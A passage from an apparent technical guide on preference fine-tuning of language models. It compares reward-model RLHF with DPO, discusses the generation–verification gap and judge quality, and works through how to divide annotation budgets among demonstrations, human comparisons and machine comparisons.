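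The other arguments still apply when the demonstrations come from a stronger model, and the one about invented facts may carry more weight. Goldberg and Schulman both warned in 2023 that a small model trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to make things up, because those answers draw on facts the small model hasn't learned. Goldberg added that it might also learn to answer "I don't know" where ChatGPT did, even on questions it could have answered correctly. Exposure bias also remains. In *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026), a model that handles images and text learned from a stronger one, and the gap between its accumulated error on reference text and on its own text grew with response length.

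A stronger model can do more than write demonstrations, though, and its other uses can replace much of what human comparisons offer.

| Problem with demonstrations | With a stronger model's demonstrations | What else the stronger model can do |
|---|---|---|
| The writers' ability limits the model | The limit rises to the stronger model's level | Write several responses and keep the best |
| The model never learns which of its responses are bad | Remains | Compare the model's own responses |
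| The model trains only on other people's text | Remains | Supply next-token probabilities for text the smaller model has written |
| The model learns to state facts it does not know | Remains, and may get worse | Rewrite demonstrations to match what the smaller model knows |

Using an AI judge instead of people to compare the model's responses is still preference fine-tuning. The other options need no comparisons by people, but they all require a stronger model. A developer whose model is the strongest available has to get this information from human judgments, automatic checks or the model itself.

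## Whether to train a reward model or learn directly from the comparisons

A developer who has collected comparisons can use them to train a reward model, which is the older method, or train on them directly with DPO. Using a reward model takes more computing and engineering, but it often produces better models. This is puzzling because everything the reward model learns about people's preferences comes from comparisons that DPO could also use. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation based on the generation–verification gap.

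### Why both routes should reach the same policy

The puzzle starts from the data processing inequality, a result in information theory that no computation on a set of data can add information about where the data came from. The reward model and the scores it gives to new responses are both computed from the comparisons. If annotators' choices don't show whether they like summaries that end with a question, sampling and scoring a million more summaries won't show it either.

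Under ideal conditions, the detour through a reward model changes nothing at all. Recall that a policy implies a score for every response, $s_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$. Suppose the reward model can express exactly the scores that some policy implies, and no others. The reward-model loss and the DPO loss are then the same function, so the same parameters $\hat\theta$ minimize both, and the learned reward is $s_{\hat\theta}$. Putting this reward into the exact solution for the best policy gives

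$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{e^{\,s_{\hat\theta}(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)} = \frac{\pi_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)} = \pi_{\hat\theta}(y\mid x).$$

The constant $Z(x)$ equals one because the probabilities under $\pi_{\hat\theta}$ sum to one. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the same policy as DPO.

The argument requires that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of scores and that both training stages find their exact optimum. Swamy and colleagues first prove the result without a reference model. Their version with a reference model also requires that the policy model can represent the best policy. The result doesn't depend on the number of comparisons or the range of responses they cover.

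They prove a similar result for SPIN, which treats demonstrations as preferred to the model's own samples. In a simplified version with a linear loss, SPIN's average update is the same as SFT's. The only extra term is the average gradient of the log-probability of the model's own samples, which is always zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

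A model's own samples teach it nothing until something scores some of them higher than others.

### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

To test whether the two routes give equal results, the team used Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons of Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of open models. They trained every policy with the DPO loss, so that differences between optimizers could not explain the results. The offline version trained on the human comparisons. For the online version, the team trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model with one layer added. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new pair for the DPO loss. Both versions used the same hyperparameters and number of training steps.

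GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the online policies' responses more often. When the team cut the number of comparisons, the gap in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points. A round of online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. The online policy also scored better on the objective that both methods are supposed to optimize, and that objective doesn't involve GPT-4o.

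Part of the ideal argument must therefore fail in practice, and the team considered several explanations. One is that a policy learns more from its own samples than from other models' text. But a reward model trained on the old comparisons labels those samples, so the source of the benefit remains unclear. Another is that offline DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. However, both versions used the same form of penalty, and earlier researchers had found that adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO closed only part of the gap.

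Extra samples might also make a good policy easier to find even if they add no information, much as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier. To test this, the team added prompts from the SFT data, which nearly tripled the number of online pairs but barely changed the win rate.

Reward models might instead make better use of varied data, since Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons include summaries from many models. To test this, the team built a narrower dataset from the SFT model's summaries alone, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. Online training from the SFT model now did only about as well as offline DPO, as expected, since both methods learned from the SFT model's samples and differed only in the source of the labels. But online training still improved the policy that offline DPO had produced. A reward model may therefore add little in the first round if the comparisons already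 come from the current model, but more in later rounds, when the policy has moved away from the responses in those comparisons.

The remaining explanation, that reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses, cannot be the underlying cause. In best-of-n sampling, a separate reward model did choose better summaries than the scores implied by a DPO policy did. But the reward model was also more accurate on held-out comparisons of familiar kinds of responses, even though both models had the same starting point and training data.

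### A judge that is simpler than a writer

Swamy and colleagues propose that a good judge is simpler than a good writer, and that a simpler function takes less data to learn. The difference is easiest to see one token at a time. A reward model scores a finished response, but a policy has to choose each token before the rest exists. In the best policy, the score attached to a token must take account of every way the response might continue:

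$$q(x, y_{\le t}) = \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\middle|\;x, y_{\le t}\right].$$

Here $y_{\le t}$ is the response up to and including the new token, and the average is over the reference model's completions of it.

Suppose annotators of the beach post care only about whether a summary mentions that this is a first date, and the reward is 2 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. A summary begins "Going on", and the reference model is equally likely to continue with "my" or "a". The reference model then mentions the first date 60% of the time after "my" and 10% of the time after "a". With $\beta = 1$, the score for "my" is $\log(0.6e^2+0.4)\approx 1.58$ and for "a" is $\log(0.1e^2+0.9)\approx 0.49$, so the best policy writes "my" about 75% of the time.

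The reward model needs one rule, while the policy needs numbers like these at every position. Those numbers depend on what the reference model tends to write as well as on what annotators want. DPO has to infer them from the comparisons, but reinforcement learning can estimate them by letting the policy finish its responses and scoring the results. Sampling can therefore help without adding any information about people's preferences, because it works out the consequences of a rule the reward model has already learned.

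DPO searches among all the policies a model can represent, while the two-stage method searches only those that are best for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions about what the models can represent, DPO would find the same policy if its search were restricted to that smaller set. They know of no practical way to do this except by training a reward model and optimizing for it. Their explanation also depends on large networks learning simple functions from less data than complicated ones. Researchers have often observed this but disagree about the reason.

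Judging summaries seems to be simpler than writing them. In choosing among a policy's summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

The team then looked for tasks where the advantage should disappear. In the first, the model summarized each post in two words. Writing two words is hardly more complex than judging them, and online training improved the offline DPO policy by only about 1 percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the response in the same order. To judge this reward perfectly, a model would have to store the reference summary for every post, and it could then write a perfect response by copying the stored summary. Online training brought no improvement, although the policy could still improve, since a second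 pass of offline DPO helped slightly.

The explanation predicts these results, but neither test changes only the relative difficulty of judging. Two-word summaries also leave less room for one policy to be better than another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward depends on a text that isn't in the post, so a reward model can't learn to predict it well for new posts and would help little under almost any explanation. Swamy and colleagues' explanation also implies that the gap would close with enough comparisons, yet it stayed about the same over the range they tried. They reply that the whole dataset is probably far too small for the gap to close. Their explanation fits their own experiments best, but those experiments cover one task and one family of models.

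### Recognizing a solution without being able to write one

A policy trained with DPO can also judge responses, through the scores it implies. Several groups had found that it ranks responses less accurately than a separate reward model does. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the generation–verification gap does not explain this difference. Under that explanation, the DPO model would do worse because it has to learn to write good responses, while the reward model only has to recognize them.

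One experiment used a task where writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. The researchers trained Pythia 1B on pairs of routes in which only the preferred one was a valid cycle. On new networks, the DPO model's implied scores were higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the same DPO model produced no valid cycles when it had to write routes itself, even for the networks it had trained on.

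A model trained directly on comparisons can rank responses correctly and still rarely produce a correct one, because the implied score depends on how much training has changed a response's probability, not on how large that probability is. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the model need not raise the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. If the reference model finds a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model can rank routes perfectly while finding a valid one only about once in seven billion attempts.

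The experiment refutes the claim that a DPO model ranks responses poorly because it must also learn to write them. As Razin and colleagues note, it does not refute the claim that RLHF produces better policies because judging responses is easier to learn than writing them. But it weakens Swamy and colleagues' account, since they also used the difficulty of writing to explain why separate reward models are more accurate on held-out comparisons. The result is not a success for DPO either, because a policy that can rank routes but not write them is useless. Reinforcement learning probably wouldn't help a policy that never samples a valid route.

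Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to surface wording. Suppose that training leaves the model's internal representations fixed, and let $h(x,y)$ be the representation of a prompt and response. After a training step on a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, a separate reward model changes its score for another response $y'$ to the same prompt in proportion to

$$\big\langle h(x,y'),\; h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big\rangle.$$

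Training a reward model on a comparison raises its score for another response $y'$ if the model's representation of $y'$ is more like that of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Because these representations largely capture meaning, what the model learns also applies to paraphrases. With DPO, the change in the implied score also depends on whether the responses use the same tokens. Making "first ever date" more likely can make "never dated before" less likely, although a reader would take them to mean the same thing, because probability is divided among the phrases that would fit in the same place.

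In a small test, the researchers wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained models to prefer agreement. When the answers were paraphrased, separate reward models still ranked every pair correctly, while the DPO models ranked only about 2% correctly. Experiments with ordinary data and six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters gave less extreme results.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy of separate reward model | Accuracy of DPO's implied score |
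|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and programming | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Problems from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and programming | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The separate reward model does better when the subject stays the same and the wording changes, which is roughly what happens when a policy drifts during training. But the DPO model was ten points more accurate when both were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and programming.

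Razin and colleagues point out that reliance on surface wording could itself explain why DPO policies are often worse. Their proof that DPO's scores fail on unseen tokens covers one-token responses, so making responses very short should not fix the problem. Yet online training lost nearly all its advantage when summaries were two words long, which is slight evidence against this explanation. Both causes may well operate in longer text.

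### When each method has the advantage

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that both models are expressive enough and analyze the case of unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus the usual KL penalty.

| Can the reward model represent people's true preferences? | Can the policy model represent the best policy? | Result |
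|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO does at least as well, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win, though they tie if both models can express the same scores |

When the policy model is too limited, reinforcement learning still finds the best policy the model can represent, while DPO finds the policy whose implied scores best reproduce annotators' choices, which may be a worse one. When the reward model is too limited, RLHF optimizes for a mistaken reward, a problem DPO avoids because it doesn't use a separate reward model. The policy and reward model may differ a lot in capacity. For example, OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

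Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with a GPT-2 model of 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. RLHF did better than an online form of DPO when they weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, but online DPO did better when they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and final layer. These experiments are small, but they suggest that it is useful for developers to ask whether the policy or the reward model is more likely to fall short.

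With limited comparisons, the two methods can differ in error even when both models are sufficiently expressive. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which responses have two tokens and $d$ measurable features, of which only $k$ affect people's preferences for the first token. From $n$ comparisons, a reward model can reach an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 50$, $k\log d$ is about 345, so DPO would need roughly three times as many comparisons to reach the same error if the constants were equal. DPO can't use the fact that only $k$ features matter because its token scores mix people's preferences with the reference model's tendencies, as in the beach example.

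However, the faster rate requires a method that searches for the right features, which is slow when there are many. For an efficient method, the paper proves only an error bound of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than DPO's rate for large datasets. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method. The paper's experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 safety comparisons are stronger practical evidence, because a separate reward model learned more from small samples than DPO's implied score did.

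### How much a stronger judge helps

If a reward model's advantage comes from judging responses well, a better judge should produce a better policy. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained the same policy, Qwen3 1.7B, with different judges on 3,000 mathematics problems without reference answers. Some judges were ready-made reward models that output a single score, and the others were language models that reasoned about the response before scoring it.

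| Judge used in training | Policy's average score on five mathematics competitions |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before this training) | 35.2 |
| Three ready-made reward models, 7 to 8 billion parameters | 29.8 to 36.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, trained as a judge on its own responses | 37.8 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 41.9 |
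| Qwen3 32B, trained as a judge on the policy's responses | 43.4 |

Better judges mostly produced better policies, but size alone doesn't explain the ranking. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge was less useful than the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, and the 120-billion-parameter judge did no better than the 32-billion-parameter one. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the reward model's size hardly mattered. The tasks probably account for much of the difference between these two sets of results, since a judge can check a short summary against the post but has to follow a mathematical argument to find a mistake in it. The weak results for ready-made reward models are also not a fair test of RLHF, because nobody had trained those models on comparisons of this policy's answers.

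The source of the judge's training data also mattered. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on responses from other models, the policy reached only 41.1 or 40.4, less than it did with the same judge before any such training. A developer who trains a reward model on public comparisons of other models' responses could have the same problem.

Training with an inaccurate verifier can leave a model worse than it was before. In another experiment, the team trained Qwen3 4B on problems whose answers are equations, matrices and similar objects, with a verifier checking each answer against a reference. When the verifier was one that agreed with people on 95% of a set of difficult cases, Qwen3 4B's average score across all tests rose from 13.3 to 31.8. A smaller verifier agreed with people on 83% of those cases, and training with it lowered the score to 9.5.

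### Models that learn from their own judgments

The 1.7-billion-parameter policy in the table improved by 3.6 points with itself as judge, which raises the possibility that a model can recognize better responses than it usually writes. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tested this for short fiction. They define a model's generation–verification gap as the average quality of the response it picks from several of its own, minus the average quality of a single response. For two responses, the gap is a product:

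$$\text{Gap} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}_{\text{variety in quality}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(p-\tfrac12)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\big]}}_{\text{skill of the judge}}.$$

$\Delta$ is the difference in true quality between the two responses, and $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the better one. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, two responses differ by 0.2 on average, and the judge is right 75% of the time regardless of how much they differ. The gap is $0.2\times(0.75-0.5) = 0.05$. It would be zero if all the responses were equally good or the judge were guessing, and negative if the judge tended to prefer worse responses. Motwani and colleagues prove that a small enough training step toward the judge's preferences raises average quality in proportion to the gap.

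In one method, a frozen copy of the original model compares the policy's stories on one criterion, such as plot or character, and each story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The method adds a new criterion every 100 steps and keeps the earlier ones. Professional annotators preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. Among Qwen3 models, the win rate over the untrained version rose steadily with size, from 54.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2% at 14 billion. But a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%, so the trend may not extend to other families. Larger policies also had larger judges, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better judging.

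The experiments also give some direct support for comparing responses instead of scoring them. For fiction, replacing comparisons with absolute scores cut the win rate from 73.9% to 55.7%. For answers to health questions, it made little difference, reducing the improvement from 14.6% to 13.4%. The researchers attribute this contrast to the criteria, because whether an answer lists the side effects of a treatment is easier to score consistently than whether a story has a clear plot.

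### The gap in people and the gap in models

These studies use "generation–verification gap" for different things, and none of them measures whether people judge better than they write.

| Gap | Who or what writes | Who or what judges | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| In people | An annotator | An annotator | Whether to collect comparisons or demonstrations |
| In learning | A policy trained on comparisons | A reward model trained on the same comparisons | Whether to use a reward model or DPO |
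| Within one model | The model | A copy of the same model | Whether people need to judge at all |

One gap can exist without the others. If annotators always chose the longer summary, a reward model could learn their rule from a handful of examples, but following that rule takes no special ability to recognize quality. Conversely, experienced lawyers might reliably recognize an argument they couldn't have written, but for reasons too subtle for a reward model to learn from a few thousand choices. Swamy and colleagues' results therefore can't support the claim that annotators recognize work better than they could produce. That claim still needs a test with people, such as the pilot described earlier.

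John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raises a more basic objection to the idea that judging is easier than writing. In a 2022 essay, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people take this intuition from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are by definition easy to check. As a counterexample from outside NP, he points out that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

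The objection is logically correct, and similar cases occur in ordinary writing. A historian can easily write a page of facts she is sure of, but checking someone else's page with twenty unfamiliar claims may take her all afternoon. Long factual answers and large pieces of code are often harder to check than to write, because the writer knows where each part came from and the judge doesn't.

Preference training doesn't need a general method of verification, though, because annotators only have to pick the better of one model's responses more often than chance. Swamy and colleagues also limit their explanation to tasks where the gap exists, so Wentworth's point doesn't undermine their results. But it means that a gap found in summarization is little evidence of one in legal advice or software, so a team has to measure it again for each kind of task.

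### Choosing a method

DPO is a sensible place to start, especially if annotators have compared responses from the current SFT model. It is the simpler method, and in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with this kind of data, the first round of online training did no better than DPO. The same comparisons can then be used to train a reward model without further labeling.

The first check compares how often the reward model and the DPO policy's implied score agree with annotators on about 1,000 comparisons held out from training. If the two disagree with each other on 200 of them, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so an advantage of five or six points would be clear. The team should repeat the check with paraphrased responses, because either one may have learned to score wording instead of quality, and with responses from the newest policy, because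 whichever one the team chooses will have to score those.

If the reward model isn't more accurate, there is little reason to optimize for it. The team would do better to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and run DPO again on those. A larger reward model is worth trying when judging a response requires following an argument or checking a calculation, but it may not help for short texts that a reader can check against a source.

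If the reward model is clearly more accurate, the team can copy Swamy and colleagues' experiment by sampling about 25 responses to each prompt from the DPO policy, having the reward model choose the best and worst, and training on these pairs with the DPO loss. The right control is a second pass of DPO over the original comparisons, with the same number of training steps. Annotators should then compare the two policies. If they prefer the one trained online, the team has gained the benefit of a reward model without the complexity of PPO. If they don't, best-of-n sampling may still be worthwhile for products where a better answer justifies the extra computing.

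Full reinforcement learning is most attractive when the policy must be small, as in a model that runs on a phone, but the reward model can be large and accurate. Shi and colleagues prove that in this situation even online DPO with perfect judgments can perform worse than RLHF. Swamy and colleagues expect a reward model to help more in long conversations and tasks with many steps, where early choices affect what happens much later, but their experiments cover only summaries.

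## How to divide an annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons

On a fixed budget, a team can buy more comparisons only by buying fewer demonstrations. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured how this split affects the final model over more than 1,000 training runs. They fixed the total number of training examples, from 100 to 20,000, and used all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them as demonstrations for SFT, with the rest as comparisons for DPO. They did this separately for four tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. The models had between 1 and 8 billion parameters.

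With fewer than about 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. With more, models generally did better as the share of comparisons rose, and spending a quarter of the budget on SFT and the rest on comparisons often worked well. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples divided this way did about as well as 20,000 examples with three quarters for SFT.

In counts, the smaller set had 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, while the larger had 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons. The larger set had more of both, so 13,750 extra demonstrations and 1,250 extra comparisons brought no clear gain. This is better evidence that extra demonstrations had stopped helping than that comparisons are especially powerful. In mathematics, the likely reason is that the problems came from a training set of about 7,500, so 15,000 demonstrations must include multiple solutions to some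 problems. Even the best split in mathematics improved only modestly on SFT alone.

The study is weaker evidence about demonstrations written by people. Language models produced the data for mathematics and instruction following. For helpfulness, the demonstrations were the highest-rated responses in an existing dataset. People wrote the summarization demonstrations from scratch, but these were the same hasty Reddit summaries that limited SFT in Stiennon and colleagues' experiment. None of the four tasks used demonstrations that well-paid annotators had written with care, and the gains from such demonstrations might have leveled off later.

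The experiments also left out reward models and reinforcement learning. Apart from DPO, the team tried only Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which also trains on a fixed set of judgments, and found similar patterns. GPT-4o judged the summaries and helpful answers. The team ignored computing costs. This is reasonable at this scale because training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75.

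*Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) fills part of this gap. It covers both reinforcement learning on the model's own responses and DPO-style methods, and examines which splits perform within 2 to 10% of the best one. The range of such splits was wide, and it was wider for larger models. A team therefore has little to gain from finding the exact best split, but it can still do badly at the extremes.

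### Why a few demonstrations matter so much

Larger shares of comparisons may work better, but skipping demonstrations altogether worked badly in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, especially in mathematics. They call this the cold-start problem. Giving less than 10% of the budget to SFT before DPO raised scores on school mathematics by 15 to 20%. The benefit was more gradual on instruction following, where the pretrained model's style was closer to what the task required.

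The mathematics data trained the model to use a fixed format of numbered steps followed by the answer on its own line. The pretrained model often gave just a number, even when the prompt asked for steps. In one test problem, two pairs of heels together cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The researchers printed one response from each version of Llama 3.1 8B and measured average response length over 50 problems.

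| Training | Average length in characters | Response to the boots problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | $94, in the right format |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | Repeats one meaningless line and gives no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 | $104, in the right format |

The researchers chose these responses as illustrations, but the lengths show the same pattern. The training solutions averaged 457 characters. DPO alone made the model write longer responses without teaching it when to stop.

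They attribute this to DPO's penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here is a pretrained model that rarely shows its working. When they weakened the penalty by lowering $\beta$, mathematics scores improved slightly. The penalty is probably not the whole explanation. Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through networks showed that a model can satisfy the DPO loss by ranking responses correctly while good ones remain too improbable for it to produce. SFT directly raises the probability of the required format.

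Even the models trained without SFT benefited indirectly from demonstrations. The responses in the mathematics comparisons came from a Llama model that the team had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked solutions. A developer with no demonstrations would have to compare the pretrained model's responses, few of which would show any steps. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without SFT, but it was a far larger model and was trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

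### What $10,000 buys

These splits count examples, so they treat a demonstration and a comparison as equally expensive. For human labels, Raghavendra and colleagues use published estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison. They describe this as a price ratio between 2:1 and 1:1, but the figures give 1.5:1 to 0.75:1.

Neither figure is a price a developer paid for chat data. The demonstration price comes from a 2021 paper on building benchmarks. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculated the comparison price of $0.67 by applying Google Cloud's list price of $0.11 per 50 words to 304 words of text, and it left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10.

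At $1.00 per demonstration and $0.67 per comparison, a team that spends a quarter of $10,000 on demonstrations gets 2,500 demonstrations and about 11,200 comparisons, so demonstrations are only 18% of the examples. To make them a quarter of the examples, as in the experiments, the team would buy about 3,300 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons. Both plans are well above the level at which SFT alone did best, and the difference between them probably matters little.

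Suppose experts write the demonstrations at $10 each, while the price of a comparison stays the same. A quarter of the money then buys 250 demonstrations, or about 2% of the examples. That may be enough to teach a format, since 100 demonstrations in 10,000 examples helped in the cold-start experiment. Keeping demonstrations at a quarter of the examples would mean buying 830 of them and only 2,500 comparisons. A demonstration here costs about 15 times as much as a comparison, but Raghavendra and colleagues simulated ratios only up to 10:1, for mathematics and instruction following. For most of the ratios they tried, they recommend spending more of the money on comparisons after some initial SFT.

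However, a task that requires experts to write demonstrations will often require experts to compare responses too. Advertised pay for AI training work varies widely. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates, with most between $35 and $150. Fortune (2026) found rates from $10 an hour for bilingual workers to $150 for finance experts at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports recruiters advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. For work in law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists $300 an hour on one platform, Surge AI, and $24 on another, Volga Partners. These are workers' wages, so a developer who hires through a platform will normally pay more.

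When the same people write demonstrations and make comparisons, the relative cost of the two depends only on how long each takes. Wu and colleagues' labelers needed 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 for a comparison. At that speed, a demonstration costs 3.6 times as much as a comparison, whatever the wage. The wage still determines how many labels the team can afford.

| Who does the work | Money for demonstrations | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
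|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators at $1.00 and $0.67 per label | A quarter | 2,500 | 11,194 |
| Experts write at $10, annotators compare at $0.67 | A quarter | 250 | 11,194 |
| People at $50 an hour do both | A quarter | 462 | 5,000 |
| Lawyers at $400 an hour do both | A quarter | 58 | 625 |
| Lawyers at $400 an hour do both | All | 231 | 0 |

If lawyers do all the annotation, every plan yields fewer than 1,000 examples, the range in which SFT alone did best. High wages can therefore make demonstrations the better choice, even though each one costs more than a comparison. The calculation is rough, because legal writing takes longer than a summary of a few pages and the 1,000-example threshold comes from much simpler tasks. Still, it suggests that a team should work out how many labels it can afford before choosing a ratio.

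### Human or machine comparisons at the same cost

A language model can also make the comparisons, and Lambert says a machine label costs less than a cent. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared the results of spending equal amounts on human and machine data. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with SFT and then DPO, on helpfulness and on summarization. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, judged each trained model's responses against reference responses.

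They took human comparisons from existing datasets and assumed a price of $1.30 each. That estimate comes from an earlier project in which people tried to provoke harmful answers from language models. Dividing its labor costs of at least $60,000 by the number of conversations gives $1.30 to $1.55 per conversation. For the machine data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and two responses to each, and a 32-billion-parameter model chose between the responses. Each pair cost 1.0 cent for helpfulness and 1.9 cents for summarization.

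Almost all of that money went to judging, because the judge voted 32 times on each pair. The helpfulness data cost about $16 to write and about $1,053 to judge. Single votes agreed with the majority 92% of the time on average, so one vote per pair would have produced slightly noisier labels for about a twentieth of a cent each.

Machine data matched or beat human data at every budget where the team tried both, from $100 to $1,000. Most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars, after which more machine data had little effect or made the model worse. Olmo 3 7B's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4% at $1,000. The share of its responses that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%, a measure that a team can check cheaply without a judge.

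On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook the best machine result only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. The team tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so the crossover could be well below $13,000. On summarization, human data never caught up. Qwen 2.5 7B won 41% of its contests before training, 20% after training on 230 human comparisons, and 53% after training on 12,000, which would cost $15,600.

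Human and machine comparisons performed similarly per label on helpfulness, despite the difference in price. The human data became competitive at $13,000, which bought 10,000 comparisons. The same number of machine comparisons costs about $100. For $1,000, the team got only 769 human comparisons, so each test with a smaller budget had too few of them to train on properly.

The experiment can't show whether people or machines judge better, because the human and machine datasets contained different prompts and responses as well as different labels. For example, the human summarization data came from Stiennon and colleagues, whose models wrote the summaries in 2020, while a much newer model wrote the machine data. This difference matters more because the team used the preferred response from each pair as SFT data, so models trained on the human dataset learned to imitate older summaries during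 SFT. Nobody wrote demonstrations for the experiment, so it also can't show whether money saved on comparisons would be better spent on writing them.

Human datasets differed a lot. The worst inferred preferences from votes on Reddit comments, and training on it made all three models worse, even after the team filtered it. Votes reflect how funny or visible a comment was as well as how helpful it was. A developer who can use only this kind of human data may be better off with a machine judge.

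### Why cheap labels stop helping

Lambert describes machine preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". A small calculation shows how this leads to the pattern in Banerjee and colleagues' results. Suppose a team wants to estimate one fact about people's preferences, such as how much they value brevity. Each label gives an estimate with variance $\sigma^2$. Human labels are right on average, while machine labels are off by a constant $b$. With a budget $B$ and prices $c_h$ and $c_m$, the expected squared errors are

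$$\text{human: } \frac{\sigma^2 c_h}{B}, \qquad \text{machine: } b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 c_m}{B}.$$

More machine labels reduce the noise but leave $b^2$ unchanged. Human labels give the smaller error once

$$B > \frac{\sigma^2 (c_h - c_m)}{b^2}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a bias of 0.01, and prices of $1.30 per human label and $0.01 per machine label, human labels become the better choice once the budget exceeds $12,900. Doubling the bias lowers this threshold to about $3,200. The threshold therefore depends strongly on how far the machine's labels differ from the preferences of the people the model will serve. Human labelers also have shared biases, which the calculation leaves out.

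Banerjee and colleagues divided $13,000 between human and machine data in several proportions, and randomly combining the two almost never beat using the better source alone. For Llama 3.1 8B on summarization, mixtures won 52 to 56% of contests, against 59% for human data and 72% for machine data. Machine comparisons are so much cheaper that spending 90% of the budget on human data still buys about 14 machine comparisons for every human one. Similarly, in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a model trained on both kinds of label beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for one trained on human labels alone.

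### Sending people only the hard cases

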